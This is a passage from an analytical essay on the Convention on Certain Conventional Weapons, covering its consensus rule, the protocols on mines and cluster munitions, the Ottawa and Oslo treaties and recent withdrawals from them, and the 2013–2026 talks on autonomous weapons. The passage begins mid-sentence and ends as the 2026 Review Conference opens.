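A year after Crootof's critique, Human Rights Watch (2016) still argued that past treaties showed a complete ban to be achievable and effective. In a later paper, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic accepted that "no single source constitutes a model response" and proposed taking different elements of a treaty from different precedents. This more modest claim is easier to defend, because Protocol IV can serve as a precedent for a ban on transfer or a duty of precaution even if it doesn't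 show that states will agree to the rest of a new treaty.

Rosert and Sauer, who wanted binding rules, advised campaigners to stop copying the laser and landmine campaigns. They recommended a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons, which would avoid having to define a banned category. They also recommended an argument based on human dignity, which would still hold if the technology improved. Crootof also favoured regulation and thought states might accept limits on weapons they would refuse to ban. She preferred a new framework convention on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

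## The consensus rule

The Convention's meetings take decisions by consensus. The chair proposes a text and declares it adopted, without a vote, if no participating state formally objects. A single state can therefore block a decision, as the United States could have done with the laser protocol in 1995 and as Russia has since done to keep incendiary weapons off the agenda. Neither the Convention nor its rules of procedure define "consensus", but delegates in Geneva use it as the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it, to mean the absence of any formal objection.

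| Method | What adoption takes | If a state stays silent | If one state objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection | The text passes | The text fails |
| Unanimous vote | A yes from every state | The text fails | The text fails |
| Majority vote | A yes from more than half, or two thirds, of those voting | Its silence usually does not count | The text can still pass |

Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote, because a government can let a text through without endorsing it. According to the United Nations summary record of the 2006 Review Conference, one delegation thought a decision on explosive remnants of war did too little to address humanitarian concerns. It did not join the consensus, but it did not oppose adoption. Under a unanimity rule, the decision would have needed that delegation's vote.

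Consensus is just as effective a veto, though, for a government willing to object in public. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that it lets a single country block a proposal, and that some other disarmament forums work differently.

### Where the rule comes from

The word "consensus" does not appear in the Convention. Article 8 requires only a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, to call a conference. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Under the consensus rule, any one party can then stop the conference from adopting anything.

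The veto depends on how the conference adopts new protocols. Under the United Nations text of Article 8, they "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". That manner was set in the negotiations of 1978 to 1980, where governments failed to agree on a decision rule.

According to the United Nations report on the preparatory sessions, some delegations wanted the rules of the General Assembly, which decides by vote, while others wanted consensus on all matters of substance. The non-aligned governments seeking bans usually had the numbers to win a vote, so the military powers had an interest in avoiding one. The delegates asked the secretariat for a paper on how other recent conferences took decisions and discussed several compromises, but agreed on none.

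In the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* (1978) for the preparatory conference, the chapter on decision-making therefore consists of the single word "Pending". The other rules still provide for votes. For example, a majority could overrule the president on a point of order, and two thirds could reopen a question the conference had already settled.

By the following spring the delegates had given up and dropped the chapter from the rules they recommended for the main conference. They also removed the remaining references to voting. In the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979), the president puts a disputed matter "to the Conference for decision", but the rules do not specify how many states must agree. The conference now "appoints" its officers instead of electing them. The main conference adopted these rules at its first meeting. A year later it adopted the Convention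 and three protocols, and its United Nations report mentions no vote.

Mathews noted that delegates to the 1974–77 conference on humanitarian law had already decided weapons questions by consensus, although they could settle other questions by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) has a chapter on decision-making with only one rule. Rule 34 provides that the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8". Article 8 refers back to the manner used in 1980, but the 1980 rules contain no provision on decision-making.

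### Could the parties vote?

There is a respectable legal case that states could adopt a protocol without consensus. The drafters of Article 8 set a numerical threshold for calling a conference, so they could also have required every state's agreement to adopt a protocol, but they did not. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

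The case against voting rests mostly on practice. "In the same manner as this Convention" most naturally means the way delegates adopted the Convention, which was without a vote. The United Nations report on the First Review Conference records that both the laser protocol and the amended mines protocol passed "by consensus". The final document of the Second Review Conference includes a statement on Rule 34 that the president read out in 2001. It affirmed that the parties had proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". Treaty interpreters consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning, and two decades of practice is fairly good evidence of such agreement.

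Still, the 2001 statement describes what the parties had done and does not commit them to doing the same in future. Sandoz, a professor of humanitarian law, likewise wrote of "consistent efforts" to adopt texts by consensus, which sounds more like a policy than a legal requirement. Mathews reported the practice without deriving it from Article 8.

A determined president might even find a way to hold a vote. Under the 2006 draft rules, the president decides points of order, and a ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. If the president ruled that a vote was in order, a state could appeal. But if the conference can act only by consensus, it would need consensus to overturn the ruling, and the objecting state would lose. States that lost on such a technicality could deny that the result was a valid protocol and refuse to agree to the next meeting's agenda. These political risks probably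 protect the consensus rule better than the wording of Article 8 does.

Article 8 also leaves some doubt about who holds a veto. Only the states bound by a protocol can amend it, so Russia has a say over a new definition of incendiary weapons, but Israel should not. For new protocols, the article gives "full participation" to every state at the conference, including states outside the Convention. Combined with the consensus rule, this would let a state that had never joined the Convention block a protocol for those that had. The rules of procedure prevent this by admitting such states only as observers. The restriction mattered in Vienna in 1995, when 40 observer states attended alongside 44 parties.

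### What one veto costs

A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Five states are negotiating how strict a new protocol should be, on a scale where 0 means no rule and higher numbers mean stricter ones. Their ideal levels are 0.5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Each state accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to its ideal as 0 is, so it accepts any level up to twice its ideal. A state whose ideal is 6, for example, accepts anything up to 12.

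| States needed for adoption | Strictest text that can pass | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All five (consensus) | 1 | The first state refuses anything above 1 |
| Any four | 12 | The state with an ideal of 6 refuses anything above 12 |
| Any three | 16 | The state with an ideal of 8 refuses anything above 16 |

No state in the example wants level 12, so if four of the states could decide without the fifth, they would probably settle on about level 8. Under consensus they get level 1, which they will accept because it is slightly better than nothing. The state that wanted level 10 is still 9 levels short of its ideal.

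The weaker text may still be worth having if the reluctant state owns most of the weapons. A text can be scored by multiplying its strictness by the share of the world's stock that it covers. A consensus text at level 1 that binds everyone scores 1. A text at level 8 that leaves out a state with half the stock scores 4, but if that state has nine tenths of the stock, the score falls to 0.8. The two texts score the same when the state has seven eighths of the stock. This calculation can support a veto for the main owner of a weapon, but not for all 128 parties on every subject.

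The calculation also assumes that the reluctant state accepts the protocol it has weakened. If it secures level 1 at the conference but then does not ratify it, the others have given up seven levels of strictness for nothing. Sandoz complained about governments that did this.

### Two protections where one would do

The example has the first state refuse everything above level 1 as though the protocol would bind it, which is odd for this Convention because Article 4(3) lets each state choose its protocols. If the state worried only about being bound, it could let the other four adopt level 8, or even 12, and stay out. The Convention thus protects a reluctant state in two ways, by letting it decline the protocol and by letting it stop everyone else from adopting it. The right to decline seems to be enough, as it was for the United States over Protocol III.

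A government that also insists on the veto must think that a protocol can hurt it even if it does not join. This might happen in three ways.

Once most countries have condemned a weapon in a treaty, a government that keeps it looks bad, and its allies may become reluctant to fight alongside it. Worrying about this stigma is reasonable, since Human Rights Watch suggested that the stigma around blinding lasers may have influenced states outside Protocol IV. But the veto is a poor defence because it works only inside the Convention, and governments that care enough can negotiate the same ban elsewhere, as they did with mines and cluster munitions. Using the veto also damages a government's reputation, as Russia has found at repeated meetings. And it is hard to see why a treaty should protect its members from disapproval.

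A treaty rule can become customary law, which binds states that never signed the treaty. Sandoz thought this had happened to the bans on using chemical and biological weapons. For a military power, this is a more serious risk than embarrassment, because it could become legally bound by a rule it had deliberately declined to accept.

But customary law has its own safeguards. On the usual view, a state that objects openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it. A rule also forms slowly, if at all, when the states that own the weapon act against it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no specific customary ban on using nuclear weapons, partly because the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence. These safeguards make the veto look less necessary, though they are imperfect, because a government has to keep objecting for years and lawyers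 may dispute whether it did so clearly enough.

One argument for the consensus rule is that it gives protocols more authority. The Convention's preamble emphasises that all states should join, "especially the militarily significant States". An army learns more about what is expected of it from a protocol that Russia, China and the United States helped to write than from one written by states that never owned the weapon. Sandoz made the practical argument that restrictions on weapons work only if they are widely accepted, and that joining the consensus should, in theory, make a government more willing to ratify.

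This is the best of the three reasons, because it offers something to the other parties as well as to the reluctant one. Its weakness is in the words "in theory", since a text gains little authority from a power that weakened it and then stayed out. Sandoz thought that the mine ban treaty had "indisputable authority" because it had so many parties, although some major powers had stayed away from its negotiation. The argument also supports trying hard for consensus, but not an absolute veto. A conference could spend most of its time looking for a text that everyone can accept, and vote by a two-thirds majority only if that fails. The humanitarian law conference of the 1970s had that option for everything except weapons, and each state could still decline to join its treaties.

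Bargaining explains the double protection better than any of this does. The military powers had been reluctant to discuss these weapons from the start, and might not have come to a conference where they expected to be outvoted. Consensus was probably one of their conditions for attending, and a government that has a veto has little reason to give it up just because it is redundant.

### A veto on discussion

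The consensus rule covers the rules of procedure, the agenda and the mandates of working groups as well as protocols, so a government can block discussion of a subject long before anyone has drafted a text. The reasons for letting a state block a protocol are much weaker for discussion, which creates no customary international law and carries little if any stigma.

The mandate for the talks on autonomous weapons requires consensus. The Group of Governmental Experts, a working group open to all parties, is to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements for a possible instrument (United Nations, 2025). The mandate leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. Under the consensus rule, a single government can object to the group's elements, then to a mandate to negotiate, and finally to the protocol.

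A procedural dispute alone can disrupt the parties' work. Varella reported that Russia's dispute over observers in November 2024 forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting in informal mode. A year later, Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted that the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 Review Conference, and that it seemed hard to find any delegation willing to chair it. The group was not surprised, given that some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings.

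Negotiations begin with discussions, and a state can refuse a negotiating mandate more easily than a finished treaty with a hundred supporters. A defender of the veto could cite this as a reason to keep it, but this is a tactical advantage, not evidence of a harm that states couldn't prevent by staying out of a protocol.

Replacing consensus with voting would not remove every obstacle to a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2022) listed three other obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons within the Convention: the parties have no common purpose, they set no deadlines, and some try to restrict who may take part. A majority could set a deadline and admit observers, but it could not give the military powers a reason to accept the result.

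## Protocols that came late, came out weak or failed

Between 1995 and 2011, the Convention's parties tried to reach consensus on four problems caused by explosive weapons. They agreed on stricter rules for anti-personnel mines and on clearing unexploded munitions, but not on anti-vehicle mines or cluster munitions. States that wanted a complete ban went outside the Convention to write their own treaty on two occasions.

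### Anti-personnel mines, 1995–96

When talks on revising the 1980 mines protocol began, about twenty states wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines. By the end, forty did, according to Mathews. Several major military powers refused a ban but were willing to tighten the existing rules. Other governments favoured a ban but saw that it would never get consensus, so they worked on the tighter rules instead.

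The Vienna session ended on 13 October 1995 with no agreement on mines, and The Times reported that the conference had fallen apart. The ICRC then launched the first international media campaign in its history, to turn the public against the weapon. Delegates met again for a week in January 1996 and for a third session from 22 April to 3 May, when they adopted Amended Protocol II. Besides extending the rules to civil wars, it made these main changes:

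- Every anti-personnel mine must be detectable with commonly available equipment.
- Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, with a back-up that makes them inert if this fails.
- Mines laid by hand must either have the same features or stay inside a fenced, marked and monitored area.
- Armies may not fit mines with devices that set them off when a detector passes over them.
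- States may not transfer mines that break the rules, and must clear mined areas under their control without delay once the fighting ends.

The self-destruction rule has two stages. If an army fires 10,000 mines into a valley, no more than 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than ten may still work after 120 days. The rule exempts hand-laid mines inside a fence, which can stay live for decades.

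Matheson reported that the United States had proposed most of this and had already adopted it for its own forces, because long-lived, undetectable mines endanger any army that later crosses the ground. Russia and China had very large stocks of mines that did not meet the new rules and were hard to persuade. The protocol made acceptance easier by letting a state postpone some of the technical requirements for up to nine years.

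Matheson argued that the amended protocol's rules, if armies followed them, would prevent most civilian casualties like those in Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique. The ICRC called the protocol "woefully inadequate" and expected it to do little about the suffering. The ICRC's judgement was more realistic, because Matheson's depends on compliance. Fencing, monitoring and recording a minefield takes a disciplined army with trained engineers, which many of the forces laying mines in those wars were not. Sandoz added that factories could keep making and selling mines as long as some uses were legal, and that outsiders could hardly tell afterwards whether an army had used them legally.

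### The Ottawa Treaty

In October 1996, five months after the amended protocol was adopted, Canada hosted a meeting of 50 states and 24 observers on how to achieve a ban on anti-personnel mines. The foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, describes how the organisers worked with campaign groups, brought together small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and avoided the UN bodies that decide by consensus.

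Delegates adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they may not make reservations. The treaty's negotiators started much later than those who worked on Amended Protocol II, but the treaty took effect in March 1999, about three months after the protocol.

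### Explosive remnants of war, 2003

Unexploded shells and bombs can kill people for years after a war, much as mines do. The ICRC brought the subject to the Convention after the 1999 Kosovo war, arguing that cluster munitions had caused many civilian casualties in that war. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode, especially on soft ground.

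The ICRC proposed both duties after a war and limits on the weapons themselves. Only the postwar duties became binding in Protocol V, which the parties adopted on 28 November 2003.

| ICRC proposal, as reported by Matheson | Protocol V |
|---|---|
| Users must clear unexploded munitions or help to clear them | The state controlling the land must clear it; users elsewhere must help "where feasible" |
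| Users must warn civilians | Parties must take feasible precautions, including warnings, on land they control |
| Munitions must be detectable and destroy themselves | Nothing binding; states are "encouraged" to make munitions more reliable |
| No cluster munitions against military targets inside towns and villages | Nothing |

Switzerland had also proposed that at least 98 per cent of bomblets should work. This figure was not extravagant, since the Pentagon had announced a goal of 99 per cent for its future cluster munitions in January 2001, though that goal did not cover existing stocks. Matheson expected the United States and other modern forces, which relied heavily on cluster munitions, to be cautious about limits on where they could use them. Sandoz confirmed that governments considered these weapons too useful to give up and could not reach consensus on a ban. From the end of 2002,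 the negotiators' mandate covered binding measures only for the period after a conflict.

Even the duties that survived have many qualifications. Suppose an army withdraws across a border and leaves unexploded shells in its neighbour's farmland. Under Article 4, it should have recorded what it fired "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After the fighting, it must hand over the records as far as practicable, subject to its "legitimate security interests". Under Article 3, the neighbour must clear the fields as soon as feasible, and the army's government must provide money, equipment or experts where feasible.

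The article uses the word "shall", so the Arms Control Association went slightly too far in summarising it as obliging no party to give assistance. But a government that claimed to be too poor to help, or on too bad terms with its neighbour, would be hard to contradict. The binding duties also apply only to munitions left after the protocol took effect for the state concerned. For older munitions, such as the bombs still in the ground in Laos, an affected state can ask for help from parties "in a position" to give it.

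Protocol V is still useful. Deminers work faster when they know what an army fired and where, and no earlier treaty had required armies to keep such records for ordinary shells and bombs. As Matheson pointed out, armies also had their own reasons to address the problem, since a shell that fails to explode has missed its target and may later injure the side that fired it. Even so, the parties reached only a modest agreement.

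### Anti-vehicle mines

The Ottawa Treaty and the strictest technical rules in Amended Protocol II cover only anti-personnel mines. The protocol does not require anti-vehicle mines to be detectable, and it requires scattered ones to destroy or neutralise themselves only "to the extent feasible". A footstep does not normally set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a bus or an aid lorry can. The ICRC reported that relief agencies often had to reduce or stop deliveries where roads were mined and they had no other way in.

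In 2001, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a new protocol that would mainly require all anti-vehicle mines to be detectable and scattered ones to destroy themselves, with a back-up that deactivates them if they fail to. The American military thought such mines could stop or divert tanks just as well, without endangering its own troops later.

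China and Russia objected. Matheson had expected resistance, since many armies consider these mines important and some believed that the military advantages of undetectable or long-lived ones outweighed the danger to civilian traffic. If a relief agency can find a mine, so can an attacking army. Replacing old mines would also have cost money, mostly for countries with large stockpiles.

The talks continued until the Third Review Conference in November 2006, where states could not agree on a protocol. Twenty-five states, including the United States, then issued a joint declaration that, as national policy, they would use anti-vehicle mines outside marked and fenced areas only if the mines were detectable and had a limited active life. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China joined it.

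With 25 states, the group exceeded the twenty that a protocol needs to take effect, but the consensus rule stopped it from having one.

The 25 could have turned their declaration into a separate treaty, but did not try. No mass campaign supported them, and their main aim was probably to change what Russia and China did. A treaty without those two would mainly have bound armies that had already decided to restrict themselves.

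### Cluster munitions

Israel fired very large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the Review Conference that November, the parties could agree only to discuss the weapon, not to negotiate on it. Norway began separate talks in February 2007, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, usually called the Oslo convention. States adopted it in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December.

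The Oslo convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It exempts certain weapons by technical tests instead of by stated purpose, so a government cannot get round the ban by describing an ordinary cluster bomb differently. For example, a munition is exempt as a precision weapon only if it contains fewer than ten bomblets, and each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can pick out a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

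The separate talks influenced the CCW parties, who agreed in November 2007, nine months after Norway's first meeting, to negotiate on cluster munitions after all. Four years later, the Fourth Review Conference considered a draft sixth protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones with at least one approved safeguard, such as a self-destruction device, and let states postpone this requirement for up to twelve years.

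The United States promoted the draft, and other countries with large stocks of cluster munitions, including Russia, China, India and Israel, were broadly willing to accept it. American officials estimated that states outside the Oslo convention, which bans these weapons, held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stock. Even a weak rule that those states accepted might therefore have removed more old weapons than a ban they had refused to join.

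About fifty states rejected the draft on the last day, in November 2011. Most had joined or signed the Oslo convention. They argued, along with the ICRC and campaign groups, that a new treaty should not approve weapons that an existing one had just banned.

Supporters of a ban were now using the veto, which reversed the usual roles. They could have declined the protocol and kept their duties under the Oslo convention, but they feared that other states would cite a UN protocol to justify using newer cluster bombs. The Oslo convention also requires its members to do their best to discourage non-members from using the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with helping to adopt rules for its use.

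Because of their decision, the largest owners still have no treaty rule specifically on cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them heavily since 2022. The draft might not have reduced that use much, since a state that took the full twelve years could still have been firing unimproved newer munitions in 2023. But it would have barred the states that accepted it from using the oldest and generally least reliable weapons. The fifty gave up that gain to protect the clarity of a norm that the owners had not accepted.

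### No new weapons rule since 1996

Amended Protocol II, adopted on 3 May 1996, is the Convention's most recent binding rule on which weapons an army may use or how. The 2001 amendment extended the existing rules to civil wars but added no new ones. Protocol V is newer, but it does not restrict any weapon. A state that has accepted it may still fire the same munitions, including bomblets that often fail to explode, at the same targets as before.

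The duty to clear up arguably restricts unreliable munitions indirectly, by making them more expensive to use. The effect is probably small, since most of the clearance falls on whoever controls the land, and the user's share depends on what is feasible.

### Inside and outside the Convention

The two outside treaties are much stricter than their counterparts in the CCW, and the main military powers have stayed out of both.

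| | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Treaty | Protocol V | Oslo convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mines and booby-traps | Anti-personnel mines | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | Cluster munitions |
| Use | Restricted | Banned | Unrestricted | Banned |
| Production and stocks | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Parties | 107 | 162 | 99 | About 110 |
| China, Russia, United States | All inside | All outside | All inside | All outside |
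| India, Israel, Pakistan | All inside | All outside | Israel outside | All outside |

The Ottawa figure comes from Global Rift and is for December 2026. The charity Humanity & Inclusion gives a higher total for the Oslo convention. It counts 123 states committed to the convention's goals after Lithuania left, including about a dozen that have signed but not ratified.

The Ottawa Treaty took an early lead in membership over Amended Protocol II and now has 55 more parties. But the same six military powers have stayed out of both the Ottawa Treaty and the Oslo convention, and they own a large share of the weapons.

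### Does leaving the forum work?

Supporters of the outside treaties can cite results. Global Rift, drawing on the campaigners' Landmine Monitor, reported that 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 had cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

States outside the Mine Ban Treaty changed their behaviour too. The United States never joined, because it wanted mines for the Korean peninsula. Even so, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that the United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance.

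Mine casualties also seem to be well below the early-1990s estimate of up to 27,000 a year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier number is a rough estimate and the later one is a minimum count that includes casualties from other explosive remnants. Clearance programmes and the end of several long wars also contributed to the fall. The 2025 total is the highest since 2020, and Human Rights Watch linked it to new use and production of mines.

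The treaties have since started to lose members along Russia's border.

| State | Treaty | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Oslo | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its defence officials wanted to deter an invasion and to fight more easily alongside allies that still had cluster munitions. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025) gives the dates of the withdrawal.

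The governments leaving the Ottawa Treaty gave similar reasons. Poland argued in its notice of withdrawal (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by its restraint. Finland said in its notice (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025) that it wanted anti-personnel mines back for its defence in case of a long, large-scale war.

They also had a legal reason to hurry. A state at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from a defence research centre in Tallinn, explains that this rule already applied to Ukraine, and that its neighbours wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally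 since it joined, but that argument is weak because the treaty was written specifically for war.

A rule against leaving during a war may therefore have encouraged some states to leave early. Without it, the five might have waited to see whether Russia attacked, although they would then have had no time to build factories or train troops.

Watts defended the withdrawals in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) as a normal part of the law of war, which states adjust as their security changes. He added that many members had joined when they faced no serious threat of land invasion, or had allies that could still use mines. The ICRC took the opposite view of Lithuania's first exit, from the cluster munitions ban, arguing in *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* that leaving any humanitarian treaty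 "tears at the fabric of international law".

Watts is right about the law, since the treaty has a withdrawal clause and the five followed it. His observation about who joined is also the strongest objection to the claim that leaving the forum works. If states give up a weapon mainly when they do not expect to need it, a count of 162 members exaggerates how much the treaty will restrain states in a major war. The five withdrawals barely change that count, but the states that left include most of the members with a land border with Russia. Norway is the only one of Russia's NATO neighbours that stayed.

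Outsiders have also become less restrained. On 2 December 2025, the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American commanders use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time, anywhere in the world. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce anti-personnel mines.

None of this shows that staying inside the CCW would have worked better. Russia accepted Amended Protocol II in 2005 but has still used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). The protocol permits mines that meet its conditions, so being a party does not stop Russia from laying them. The five states kept the CCW's rules, which still let them lay mines, and did not choose them over Ottawa's for better protection of civilians.

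The Ottawa Treaty achieved a large reduction in peacetime and put pressure on some non-members for about 25 years, which is more than the amended protocol achieved. Sandoz saw treaties made outside the CCW as a complement to it that would discourage states from abusing consensus. The record is mixed. Norway's initiative pushed the CCW's parties to negotiate on cluster munitions, but once the Oslo convention existed, its members had a reason to refuse anything weaker, and the CCW negotiation failed.

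### What still binds the states that left

A state that leaves the Ottawa Treaty keeps its obligations under the CCW. A United Nations conference report listed Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania as parties to Amended Protocol II in 2002, and Poland accepted the protocol in 2003. The five can now make, own and lay anti-personnel mines, but they must still follow the protocol's rules, including the requirement that the mines be detectable.

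These rules affect current plans in Poland and the Baltic states. Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026) reported Prime Minister Donald Tusk's announcement that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat. If Polish troops use long-lived mines, they must fence and monitor the minefields to keep civilians out. If they don't have time for that, they must use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. Poland must also record where it lays mines and clear them after the war. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only once fighting has begun, which would avoid endangering civilians in peacetime but leave engineers even less time to build fences.

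Lithuania has no such rules to fall back on for cluster munitions, because the 2011 draft failed. General humanitarian law still forbids Lithuania to attack civilians or fire indiscriminately. Under Protocol V, which it accepted in 2004, it must keep records of the cluster munitions it fires, as far as practicable, and clear unexploded bomblets from land it controls.

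## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The Convention's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 they declined to open treaty negotiations and gave their experts two more years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text would be binding.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The 2013 decision only asked a chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which can recommend a protocol but cannot adopt one.

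In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The first says that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Another keeps people responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Governments could accept these principles without changing much of what they did. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argued that the law's requirements often depend on how soldiers use a weapon, and called on the group to clarify the law by studying how armies had already used autonomous functions.

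The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, went no further. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any progress towards binding rules, and that the outcome did not reflect eight years of work. The expert group got ten more days of meetings, with instructions to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to its next report, GGE on LAWS (2022). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

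In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and reporting by the 2026 Review Conference. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) repeats this mandate. In diplomacy, "instrument" can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about whether to make new law could all accept the word.

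The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the results in a draft that he revised between sessions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with a warning that no part of it had consensus until all of it did. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The chair urged delegations not to introduce new ideas.

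The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises it. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can kill, and that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. This definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

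States should keep such weapons under responsible human command and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also set suitable limits on target types and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. Other measures deal with biased data and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily).

The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to ban or restrict. It said that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support but was missing from the final text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

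### Ban some systems, restrict the rest

Many supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on all the others. They disagree about which weapons to ban. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people.

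Three invented weapons show the difference:

| Weapon | Seven European states | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for 20 minutes | Restricted | Restricted |
| A supervised drone that patrols a battlefield and attacks anyone carrying a rifle | Restricted | Banned |
| A swarm that changes its own list of targets after launch and ignores recall orders | Banned | Banned |

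The restrictions in the second tier would resemble the measures in the September report. For example, a commander might have to limit the missile to a particular area and period, and check that no ferries were likely to pass through. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, already combines a narrow ban with a wider duty.

Both sides have used the word "prohibition", but not always with the same meaning. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of" humanitarian law, submitted that year by the United States, Britain, Japan and seven other states. A prohibition of that kind spells out what existing law already forbids, such as a weapon that nobody could aim at a military target. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because a soldier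 may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier and no treaty specifically forbids letting a machine choose which one.

### The case against new law

The United States argued in a working paper dated 4 November 2026 that a non-binding text would be best, 日本時事新聞 reported. It said states could revise such a text easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the text by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

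American officials had other objections. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, because states still had basic disagreements. The magazine summarised the underlying fear as being that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it. Poland made a similar complaint about mines when it left the Ottawa Treaty.

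Russia, like the United States, preferred voluntary guidelines, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). In its 2024 submission to the UN, Japan asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. It considered it essential that states with advanced technology take part, and saw consensus as the way to achieve this.

Guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty, and that matters for software. The argument that guidelines would be faster is weak, though. The Convention's last three protocols each took between two and a half and three years to enter into force, so a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 might take effect in 2031, the year in which the United States proposed to report on its guidelines.

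The point about protecting civilians counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it is weaker against a two-tier treaty, which would let armies keep most of them. The objection about basic disagreements was also weaker by 2026, because the expert group had agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of measures.

### The quarrel over observers

The Seventh Review Conference was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni as president. Before delegates could discuss autonomous weapons, Russia objected to the arrangements for observers.

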